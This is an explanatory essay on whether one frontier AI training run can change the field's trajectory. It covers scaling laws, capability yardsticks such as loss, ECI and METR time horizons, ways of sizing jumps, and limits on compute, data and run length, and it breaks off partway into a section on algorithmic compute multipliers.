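# Can a single training run change the trajectory of AI?

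## Training runs, and what it would mean for one to change the trajectory

Every large AI model comes from a training run, in which a cluster of chips adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, over weeks or months. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, train the most capable models. The most capable models at a given date make up the frontier, and the trajectory of AI is how that frontier changes over time.

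People who study AI's trajectory disagree about how much depends on any one run. Some think a small team with a new method or an unusually large cluster can change the whole field's course in a few months. Others think a run only produces advances that years of growth in chips, data and research have already made possible, and that if one company had not done it, another would have fairly soon. The answer matters for forecasting, because past trends are a poor guide if single runs can upend them. It also matters for policy, because delaying or inspecting one run is very useful if nobody else is close, but does little if five rivals are a month behind.

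People disagree partly because "change the trajectory" can refer to several quite different events. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a training run works and how researchers measure its result.

### How a frontier model is made

Researchers start work on a new model well before the main run, using models small enough to train in minutes or days. They vary the mix of data, the network's architecture, or the optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the parameters), and keep what helps. They also train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate it to the size they plan to build. This lets them predict fairly closely how well the big model will do at its basic task before they pay for it. OpenAI built the training system for GPT-4 around this kind of predictability.

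Some of the small-scale work happens in public. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips as fast as they can. Muon, an optimizer contributed to the contest, was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models. Some of the credit for those models' quality therefore belongs to a method that other people worked out on eight chips, rather than to the runs that produced the models.

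A training run starts with pretraining, usually its longest stage. The model works through a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, because a system that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki thinks the field's other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

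DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, gives a sense of scale, because DeepSeek published the details. According to the notes that the research group Epoch AI keeps on it, pretraining ran for 55 days over 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.664 million chip-hours, which works out at about 2,000 chips running day and night. The usual measure of such an effort is compute, the number of arithmetic operations. For a language model it is roughly six operations per parameter per token:

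compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters on any given token. Its training run was modest by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, six times as many as DeepSeek-V3. That estimate could be off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

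Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts a large number of tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. At Anthropic, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It used to take little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 needed only about 0.1 million chip-hours after pretraining, under 4% of what pretraining had used. Less than a month later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that RL has trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further, which took nearly a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, according to Epoch AI's notes. For Grok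 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI could only say that RL used somewhere between a tenth as much compute as pretraining and an equal amount.

V3 and R1 also show why releases are a bad way to count runs. Strictly, a training run is one continuous process of fitting a model's parameters that ends in a usable model. But a company can put one base model through RL several times and sell each result under a new name. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* argues that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, related in ways the company keeps secret. So when a new model surprises people, outsiders often cannot tell whether it came from a new pretraining run or from a few weeks of RL on a year-old base model, which makes it hard to say what one run did.

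### Three yardsticks

The most direct measure of a base model is its loss: how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next one. Do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

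loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln(probability assigned to the token that in fact came next)

where T is the number of tokens. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the sum and a probability of one quarter contributes 1.39, so lower is better. Log-perplexity and cross-entropy are other names for the same quantity.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar losses, though users found the models very different. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews on figures that OpenAI released in November 2026, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own data. These correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 37% and 40% for the correct next token. The report also passes on Pachocki's warning that text has an unknown amount of irreducible randomness, and that as models approach that floor, a tiny drop in loss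 may come with a large gain in ability.

Loss is an attractive measure for judging a single run because it falls smoothly as compute grows and a laboratory can forecast it. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it depends on the training data and on how a developer cuts text into tokens, so a loss of 0.9 at one company is not equivalent to 0.9 at another. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, notes that, in an extreme case, a model incapable of producing the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be brilliant. The most serious problem is that loss describes only the base model, so it doesn't reflect anything that happens in RL.

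To see how much that matters one needs a measure of finished models. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, are the obvious candidate, but each is useful only over a limited range. Models score near zero when a benchmark is new and near 100% a few years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, stitches many of them onto one scale. Epoch AI gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, on the assumption that

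expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, using the same method but adding its internal benchmarks.

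Models with nearly the same loss can score very differently on capability indexes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports figures from a comparison Anthropic made in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first full reasoning model, o1, have the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the AECI and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal loss score 130, 133 and 140. Ivanov found the same pattern in 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. With the base model's loss held fixed, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best such models were improving overall. Closed models may differ, but the effect looks, if anything, larger at OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed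 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while ECI rose by 27 points.

ECI has its own weaknesses. A model that excels at only one thing gets a low score because the index rewards breadth. Developers can raise a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the whole set, and the error bars near the frontier are now about three points either way. More fundamentally, Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the S-shaped curve in the formula is an assumption, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. ECI is therefore fairly reliable for ranking models, but much less reliable for judging how many times bigger one gain was than another.

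The last yardstick, METR's time horizon, has more intuitive units. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's table of METR's results lists time horizons of about 5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

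A model with a time horizon of five hours can't necessarily replace a person for five hours. The horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs, and the tasks are tidier than real work and include hardly any work outside software. Estimates for the most capable models are also imprecise, because few tasks are long enough to test them. The range for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over twenty. The measure is also less independent of ECI than it looks. METR and ECI use S-shaped curves of the same family, and when ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five ECI points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

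### How to size a jump

All three yardsticks have awkward units. Nobody has a feel for 0.03 of loss or ten points of ECI. The research group AI Impacts studied sudden advances across many technologies and got round the difficulty by converting everything into time. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the size of a jump is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement:

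size of jump = (level reached − level the old trend predicts) ÷ old rate of progress

The worked example there is computer chess. The best programs' ratings had risen fairly steadily for years, but in 2007 the top rating was above that trend by slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate.

Stating a jump in years of progress makes different technologies comparable and removes most of the trouble with arbitrary scales, since doubling every number on an index leaves the years unchanged. It still takes judgement to decide which stretch of the past counts as the trend and whether to extend it as a straight line, and AI Impacts is open about this. The definition also fails where there was no earlier progress. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts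 excludes these cases, and the same caution applies to a model that solves the first problem ever on a new benchmark.

Whether a new model counts as a jump can depend on the measure used. GPT-4.5 came out nine and a half months after GPT-4o, with a loss lower by 0.028. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit a decline of about 0.022 a year for the period up to early 2026. At that rate, the improvement would have taken about fifteen months, so it came nearly six months early. On ECI, however, GPT-4.5 did not advance the frontier, because o1 had scored higher two months before.

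### Four ways to change a trajectory

Suppose an index of capability stands at 150 and rises by 15 points a year, about the rate that Epoch AI measured for the ECI frontier after spring 2024. A year later the trend predicts 165. Instead a laboratory releases a model that scores 175. It is 10 points above the line, and 10 ÷ 15 is two thirds of a year, so the model is eight months early. (Against the rate of about 8 points a year that held before 2024, the same 10 points would have been fifteen months.)

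What matters for the trajectory is what happens next, and the size of the jump does not settle that. Here are three continuations.

| | Month 12 | Month 20 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no special run | 165 | 175 | 180 | 195 |
| The lead fades | 175 | 175 | 180 | 195 |
| The line stays eight months ahead | 175 | 185 | 190 | 205 |
| The slope doubles | 175 | 195 | 205 | 235 |

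If the lead fades, the record stands for eight months while every laboratory, including the one that set it, catches up along the previous trend. By month 20, the best score is what it would have been without the run. One would expect this when a company has spent ahead of schedule, for example by putting next year's chip budget into this year's model.

The line can also stay eight months ahead permanently. This would happen if a one-time improvement in method went into every later model and everything else carried on as before. Each later milestone would then arrive eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. That is a real but limited change. Someone who had expected a certain ability in 2035 should now expect it in 2034.

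If the slope doubles after the initial jump, the frontier is twenty months ahead of the old trend by month 24 and thirty-two months ahead by month 36, and the gap keeps widening. The cause would have to be something with a lasting effect, such as a new kind of training that responds well to more compute, or a model good enough to speed up research on its successors. The initial jump hardly matters in this case. If the slope doubled from 165 with no jump on release day, the line would still overtake the permanent eight-month lead within eight months. The most consequential run might therefore look ordinary when it came out. A real case can also combine a one-off jump with a faster trend, as Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived.

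The three continuations are identical on the day of the release, so a commentator who declares from one score of 175 that everything has changed is guessing which row of the table will turn out to be correct.

A run can also change the trajectory by changing what other people do. The table leaves out this fourth sense because it need not involve a high score. If a cheap experiment shows that a neglected method works, investors and researchers move towards it, and thousands of their decisions change the trajectory a year or two later. OpenAI's early reasoning models are the natural candidate. After they appeared in late 2024, the leading companies put more and more of their effort into RL, and Raschka recalls that pretraining, which was still improving, came to seem boring by comparison. This kind of influence can also slow progress, since a spectacular result may draw money away from work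 that was about to succeed. It is hard to measure because no index records what laboratories would otherwise have worked on.

### The deletion test

A training run's effect is how much later someone else would have reached the same level if the run had never happened. This delay can be much smaller or much larger than the jump, which is measured against a trend line and doesn't show what the run caused.

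The toy model came eight months early, but if a rival was two months from finishing an equally good one, deleting the run would delay progress by only two months. The early arrival would then reflect progress that several laboratories had made together. A model that lands exactly on the trend could matter more, even though it appears to contribute nothing. If the same company had also set most of the earlier records, the smooth trend may be largely that company's work, and deleting its next run could leave a gap of a year. This is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI made ten of the thirteen reasoning models that Epoch AI lists as setting a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026.

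The words "someone else" matter because the test is more informative if we remove the run along with any idea that first appeared in it, and then look at the rest of the field. If we removed only the computation, the team would still have its code and cluster and would simply run it again. For DeepSeek-V3, that would have meant a delay of about eight weeks. Hardly any run matters by that standard, which is true but uninformative.

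Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of how much progress would be delayed if one training run had never happened. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026, and the next model at that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came out 47 days later with 162.5. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining alone took longer than that, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have begun its run in response to GPT-5.5 Pro. By this estimate, without GPT-5.5 Pro, AI would have reached that level less than two months later.

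If o1, released in December 2024, is removed from the record, the first match from another company is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three and a half months later. That figure is less reliable, because o1 and its preview version showed every competitor that a new approach worked. Without that demonstration, Google might have taken much longer, or it might have been on the way there already. The records don't show which. When a run introduces an idea, the gap between the first and second laboratory usually understates the run's effect, because the second could learn from the first one's success.

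### The claim in four premises

The strong form of the claim is that a small team can change the course of AI with one training run. It combines four statements, each of which could be true while the others are false.

1. One run can produce a large jump, well above what the earlier trend predicts.
2. The jump comes from that run, and not from inputs that had accumulated before it and that others also had.
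3. A small team and a few months are enough.
4. The effect lasts, as a permanent lead or a steeper slope.

What counts as "large" in the first premise should depend on how fast the field moves. AI Impacts treats jumps of more than about ten years of progress as large, and notes that they are rare in any technology. At 15 points a year, ten years of ECI progress would be 150 points, but the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is only 36 points. In AI, even a one-year lead would be a large jump.

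The deletion test applies to the second premise, which can fail in the most dramatic cases. A company that saves up chips for three years and spends them all on one model may well land far above the trend, but anyone with the same chips could have done it. The third premise depends heavily on what one counts. The final run may need few people and, by the standards of the industry, little money. Epoch AI's notes quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That figure leaves out the failed experiments, the cluster and the published research that made the run possible, and a defender of the premise has to explain why those should not count. As for the fourth premise, a run that sets a record for eight months has not changed the trajectory in any lasting way if progress then returns to the old trend.

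The strong claim needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole claim a 24% chance. The right figure is somewhat higher because the premises are not quite independent. A new idea would make it more likely both that the run itself deserves the credit and that a small team was enough. But people who are confident in one premise, usually the first, often treat that confidence as if it covered the rest.

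Weaker claims depend on fewer of these premises. The expectation that AI will sometimes surprise forecasters depends only on the first. The worry that an obscure group could suddenly overtake the leading companies depends on the first and third, and even a short-lived lead might do damage. An investor who wants to know whether a laboratory's advantage will last cares about the second and fourth, not the size of the team. Similar questions matter to a government considering whether to delay a run by six weeks, because the value of the delay depends on how soon a rival would reach the same point and whether the six weeks carry forward to all later progress.

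## Compute and data: how much a larger run can add

The most obvious way for a training run to land far above the trend is to be much larger than earlier runs. Researchers can estimate how much the extra size would help because they have measured how loss falls as models and their training data grow.

### The scaling law

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

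L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. A larger run can shrink only these last two terms, whose sum is called the reducible loss.

The main finding of Hoffmann and colleagues was that model size and training text should grow equally as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a developer should increase each by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Kaplan and others had concluded in 2020 that the same developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. To check their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat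 Gopher, an earlier model that had used the same compute on four times as many parameters and much less text.

That advice has held up better than the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a chart, refitted the formula and got clearly different values. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding in the paper made things worse. The corrected formula is

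L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

To see what a bigger run buys, start from Chinchilla and multiply compute by ten, three times over, splitting each increase evenly between parameters and tokens. (These losses come from different text and tokens than OpenAI's figures of around 0.9, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Gain from this step |
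|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each step multiplies the parameter term by 10^(−0.3478/2) ≈ 0.67 and the data term by 10^(−0.3658/2) ≈ 0.66. Each step therefore removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss and gains only about two thirds as much as the step before. The run in the last row uses a hundred times as much compute as the run in the second row but brings less than half the improvement.

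The formula is more reliable for predicting the gain from the next tenfold increase than for estimating how close models are to the loss floor, E. At Chinchilla's size, the corrected constants give a reducible loss of 0.157, while the original ones give 0.23. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E.

Later work has mostly confirmed the law and found where it fails. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis and found that its advice on dividing compute still held. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws appear even in models of a few million parameters if researchers tune them rigorously, though extrapolating from such small models requires care. The clearest flaw is the plus sign between the last two terms, which implies that the benefit of a bigger model doesn't depend on how much text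 it sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that it does. In their data, the formula was accurate for balanced runs but off by several percent when a model was very large or very small for its data. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power cut the error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At frontier scale, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs a hundredfold between the two versions, so a developer relying on the wrong one could badly misallocate the compute in a very large run.

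The faster everyone else's runs are growing, the fewer years of progress a larger run is worth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold in log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years. If compute were the only source of progress, a run with ten times the compute that the trend predicts would therefore come about 1.4 years early.

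But methods also improve, and Epoch AI estimates that this adds another factor of three a year. The field's effective compute then grows about 15-fold a year, so the same tenfold run is only ten months early. To gain a one-year lead from size alone, a developer would need about 15 times the compute of rivals with equally good methods. Limits on chips, data and time make that difficult.

### Chips and money

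The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates to have the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30% of that is a reasonable guess for what a large run achieves in practice. If the whole site worked on one model for 100 days, the total would be

1.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ operations

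This is about eight times the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and sixteen months of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by about eight and a half. So a run using all of the world's largest known data centre for more than three months would be roughly on trend.

Beating the trend by a factor of ten would take chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s for the same 100 days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Even if that stock tripled during 2026, as it did in 2025, the run would need about a third of it. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which it needed for serving customers as well as for research.

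Google is the best placed to attempt a larger run. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly three times as much as OpenAI, but about half of Google's share went to its cloud business and some of the rest went to uses such as recommendation systems. If Google and OpenAI had each used all their chips to train one model, Google's threefold advantage would have amounted to about five months of progress.

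Money is a less strict limit for the richest companies. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Companies with such budgets could pay for a run costing several billion dollars, but they couldn't use those chips to serve paying customers or test new ideas at the same time. Outside funding may eventually become harder to get. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending by the big cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, although a case study of Anthropic listed there found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

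The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's chip supply because they have been taking a larger share of it, which can't go on for long. If the top two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples, Epoch AI calculates that they will hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips, unless AI has by then sped up the economy enough to pay for many more chip factories. A developer therefore has a better chance of getting far ahead through more chips alone now than it will have in 2030.

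### Data

The last row of the table calls for 44 trillion tokens, three times what DeepSeek-V3 used. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the world's stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run on the full stock would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 54 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run will reach that size around the start of 2028. Developers would use up the stock sooner if they trained smaller models on more text than that ratio recommends, which makes the models cheaper to use. New text adds little, since *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives the growth in web text as only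 about 3% a year, compared with fourfold annual growth in pretraining compute.

If training text ran out, the gains from extra compute would shrink gradually. Suppose Chinchilla's data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and all the extra compute went into parameters. By the corrected formula, the first tenfold increase in compute would still bring 85% of the gain from growing parameters and data in balance. The second would bring 58% and the third 39%. The real shortfall is probably somewhat larger, because Videau and colleagues found that model size and data reinforce each other.

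Developers can also get more from the text they have, most simply by training on it several times. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token helps compared with a fresh one. The value falls with more repetition, and the total benefit levels off, sooner for larger models. Their fitted curve implies that for a model with Chinchilla's size and ratio of training tokens to parameters, unlimited repetition would help at most as much as adding about 60% more fresh text. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million parameters. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that repetition beyond some point makes a model worse, and that compute is then better used on a larger model.

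Better training methods delay that point. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, assuming unlimited compute. They penalised large parameter values about thirty times more strongly than usual, which discourages a model from memorising its data, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their result.

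The evidence on synthetic text is mixed. Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to be useless for models above 7 billion parameters. But Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found that the best share of rewritten text rose with compute, from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% at 10²² operations. Their 22-billion-parameter model, trained on that 32% mixture with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, though it was slightly worse on average. This is some evidence against the worry that a model can't become better than the model that wrote its synthetic training text. In a separate test, they used only 5 billion tokens of natural text and a rewriter that had seen only that text and was the same size as the model being trained. Rewriting the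 text still worked better than repeating it at every size up to 3 billion parameters.

The second result has more direct support for larger models. Qin and colleagues extrapolated from models of at most 600 million parameters, all smaller than the model that paraphrased the text, while Roberts and colleagues trained models of 3 billion and 22 billion parameters on rewritten text. What happens at the frontier is unknown, since 10²² operations is about one two-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

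A shortage of data constrains a developer training far above the trend more than it constrains its rivals. A run with fifteen times the trend's compute needs nearly four times as much data as rivals' runs, and the developer needs it all at once, while companies that follow the trend have years to find or generate more text.

### How long a run can last

A company short of chips could simply train for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that this stops paying surprisingly early. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline, and buys its chips on the day the run starts. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but starting later buys better chips. If performance per dollar grows at a yearly rate g, then a run of t years that ends on the deadline performs a number of operations proportional to

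t × e^(−gt)

The derivative is (1 − gt) × e^(−gt), which reaches zero at t = 1/g. A developer planning a run longer than 1/g would do better to start later. With the hardware estimate of g = 0.281, the limit is about 43 months.

Progress in algorithms shortens this limit a lot, because a developer mostly fixes the training method at the start of a run. Sevilla and colleagues used data from image recognition to estimate that progress at a logarithmic rate of 0.541 a year, which lowers the limit to 1/(0.281 + 0.541) years, or about 15 months. Epoch AI later updated the annual rates to 1.35-fold for hardware and threefold for algorithms. Their natural logarithms add up to 1.40, so the limit becomes 12/1.40 ≈ 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Growing budgets are another reason to delay a run, but only for a developer that can't add new chips partway through, and Epoch AI thinks developers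 can.

By the same formula, a developer gains little by approaching the limit. A run of half the ideal length still achieves 82% of the maximum, because it starts later and uses better technology. Going from 4.3 months to 8.6 therefore adds only about a fifth, and going to 17 months would leave the developer worse off than at 4.3. Longer runs are a very poor way to get ahead of the trend, but they have helped developers keep up with it. Frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. At that rate, runs would reach the limit in about May 2027, and developers would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

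It is doubtful that anyone plans runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, written in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI in 2023, tested the argument on 95 past runs. The chips in them were on average two and a half years old, and longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones, as they would have if developers were trading run length against chip quality. New chips appear only every year or two, so delaying by a few weeks usually gains nothing, and a company can keep using its chips after the run ends. Researchers connected to EleutherAI, an open research group, also said they don't plan around future hardware.

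These are good objections to the argument as a description of how developers decide. They weaken the limit itself less, because a company that never thinks about g will still lose to a rival that started six months later with better methods. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest limit Epoch AI had derived.

### Why steady growth arrives in steps

Even when compute, data and methods all improve smoothly, the public sees progress in steps, because large runs are rare. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer can usually train its largest model only once. A company whose compute grows fivefold a year and which trains a flagship model every two years would use 25 times as much compute for each flagship as for the last. Its best score would hardly move for two years, then rise by two years' worth of progress in a day, even though its compute had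 grown steadily throughout. If five such companies released flagships at different times, a new one would arrive about every five months and the frontier would move in smaller steps.

Developers who postpone scaling can make a larger jump in training compute later. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have allowed 56 times as much. The gap between 3 and 56 equals about 1.8 years of growth at that rate, and the stock of chips kept growing in the meantime. Epoch AI thought larger runs "could come back with a vengeance", although scaling did look dead from the outside. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines from late 2024 declaring that it was.

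Developers had postponed larger runs because scaling RL was cheaper. Until late 2024, they typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, so they could greatly increase RL without buying many chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and any further growth would have to come out of the overall budget. A developer can make this shift only once, so the rapid gains that came with it are a poor guide to how fast compute alone will improve later models.

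Postponement supports the first premise of the strong claim but fits poorly with the second, because rivals were building up compute over the same years. A forecaster who tracks both chip deliveries and model releases has a fair chance of anticipating it.

### The final run and the experiments behind it

The final run is also a small part of what it costs to develop a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare three companies:

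| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models they never released. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their IPO filings. The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Epoch AI took the total from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. It also assumed that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. It estimated the cost of the largest final run, GPT-4.5, from the likely size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of renting chips.

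All three shares have wide error bars. MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The shares also measure dollars, and the final run's share of operations performed is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Even so, the final run would be the main expense only if the estimates were very far off.

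For the second premise, the run itself deserves only part of the credit for a jump, because by the time it starts the developer has already spent most of the money on learning which run to do. But the premise fails only if other companies had the same inputs, and they don't have the results of the developer's private experiments. How long that advantage lasts depends on how easily rivals can copy. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked, from publications, rumours or the model's own output, could in theory repeat it for a fraction of the cost. If so, companies behind the frontier should spend relatively more on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Epoch AI observes that both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not let them skip the experiments.

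A developer's experiments may therefore be harder to replace than its training run. If OpenAI had lost every model it released in that period but kept its code and notes, retraining the models would have cost about $500 million. If it had also lost everything it learned while developing them, the cost could have been ten times as high.

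## Algorithms: how much a new method can add

A developer that can't get far more chips than its rivals may still find a better way to use the chips it has, such as a new architecture, optimizer or mix of data. Researchers compare such changes by estimating how much extra compute would have brought the same improvement, a measure called a compute multiplier.

### Measuring a compute multiplier

To measure a multiplier, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and the new one and plot performance against compute for both. They then pick a level of performance and divide the compute the old method needs to reach it by the compute the new one needs.

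By the corrected scaling law, the standard method reaches a loss of 1.886 with 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If a new optimizer reaches that loss with half as many, its multiplier is 2. Suppose a change to the architecture has a multiplier of 1.5. If the two changes don't interfere with each other, a run that uses both gets the result of three times its actual compute:

effective compute = 2 × 1.5 × 5.9 × 10²⁵ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

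A multiplier therefore converts into time the same way a larger run does. The field's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a multiplier of 3 puts a run log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.4 years, or five months, ahead of the trend. A multiplier of 10 puts it ten months ahead, as would making the run ten times larger.

Multipliers that large are rare. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and occasionally of about 10. About thirteen multipliers of 1.2 would equal one of 10, assuming they combine perfectly.

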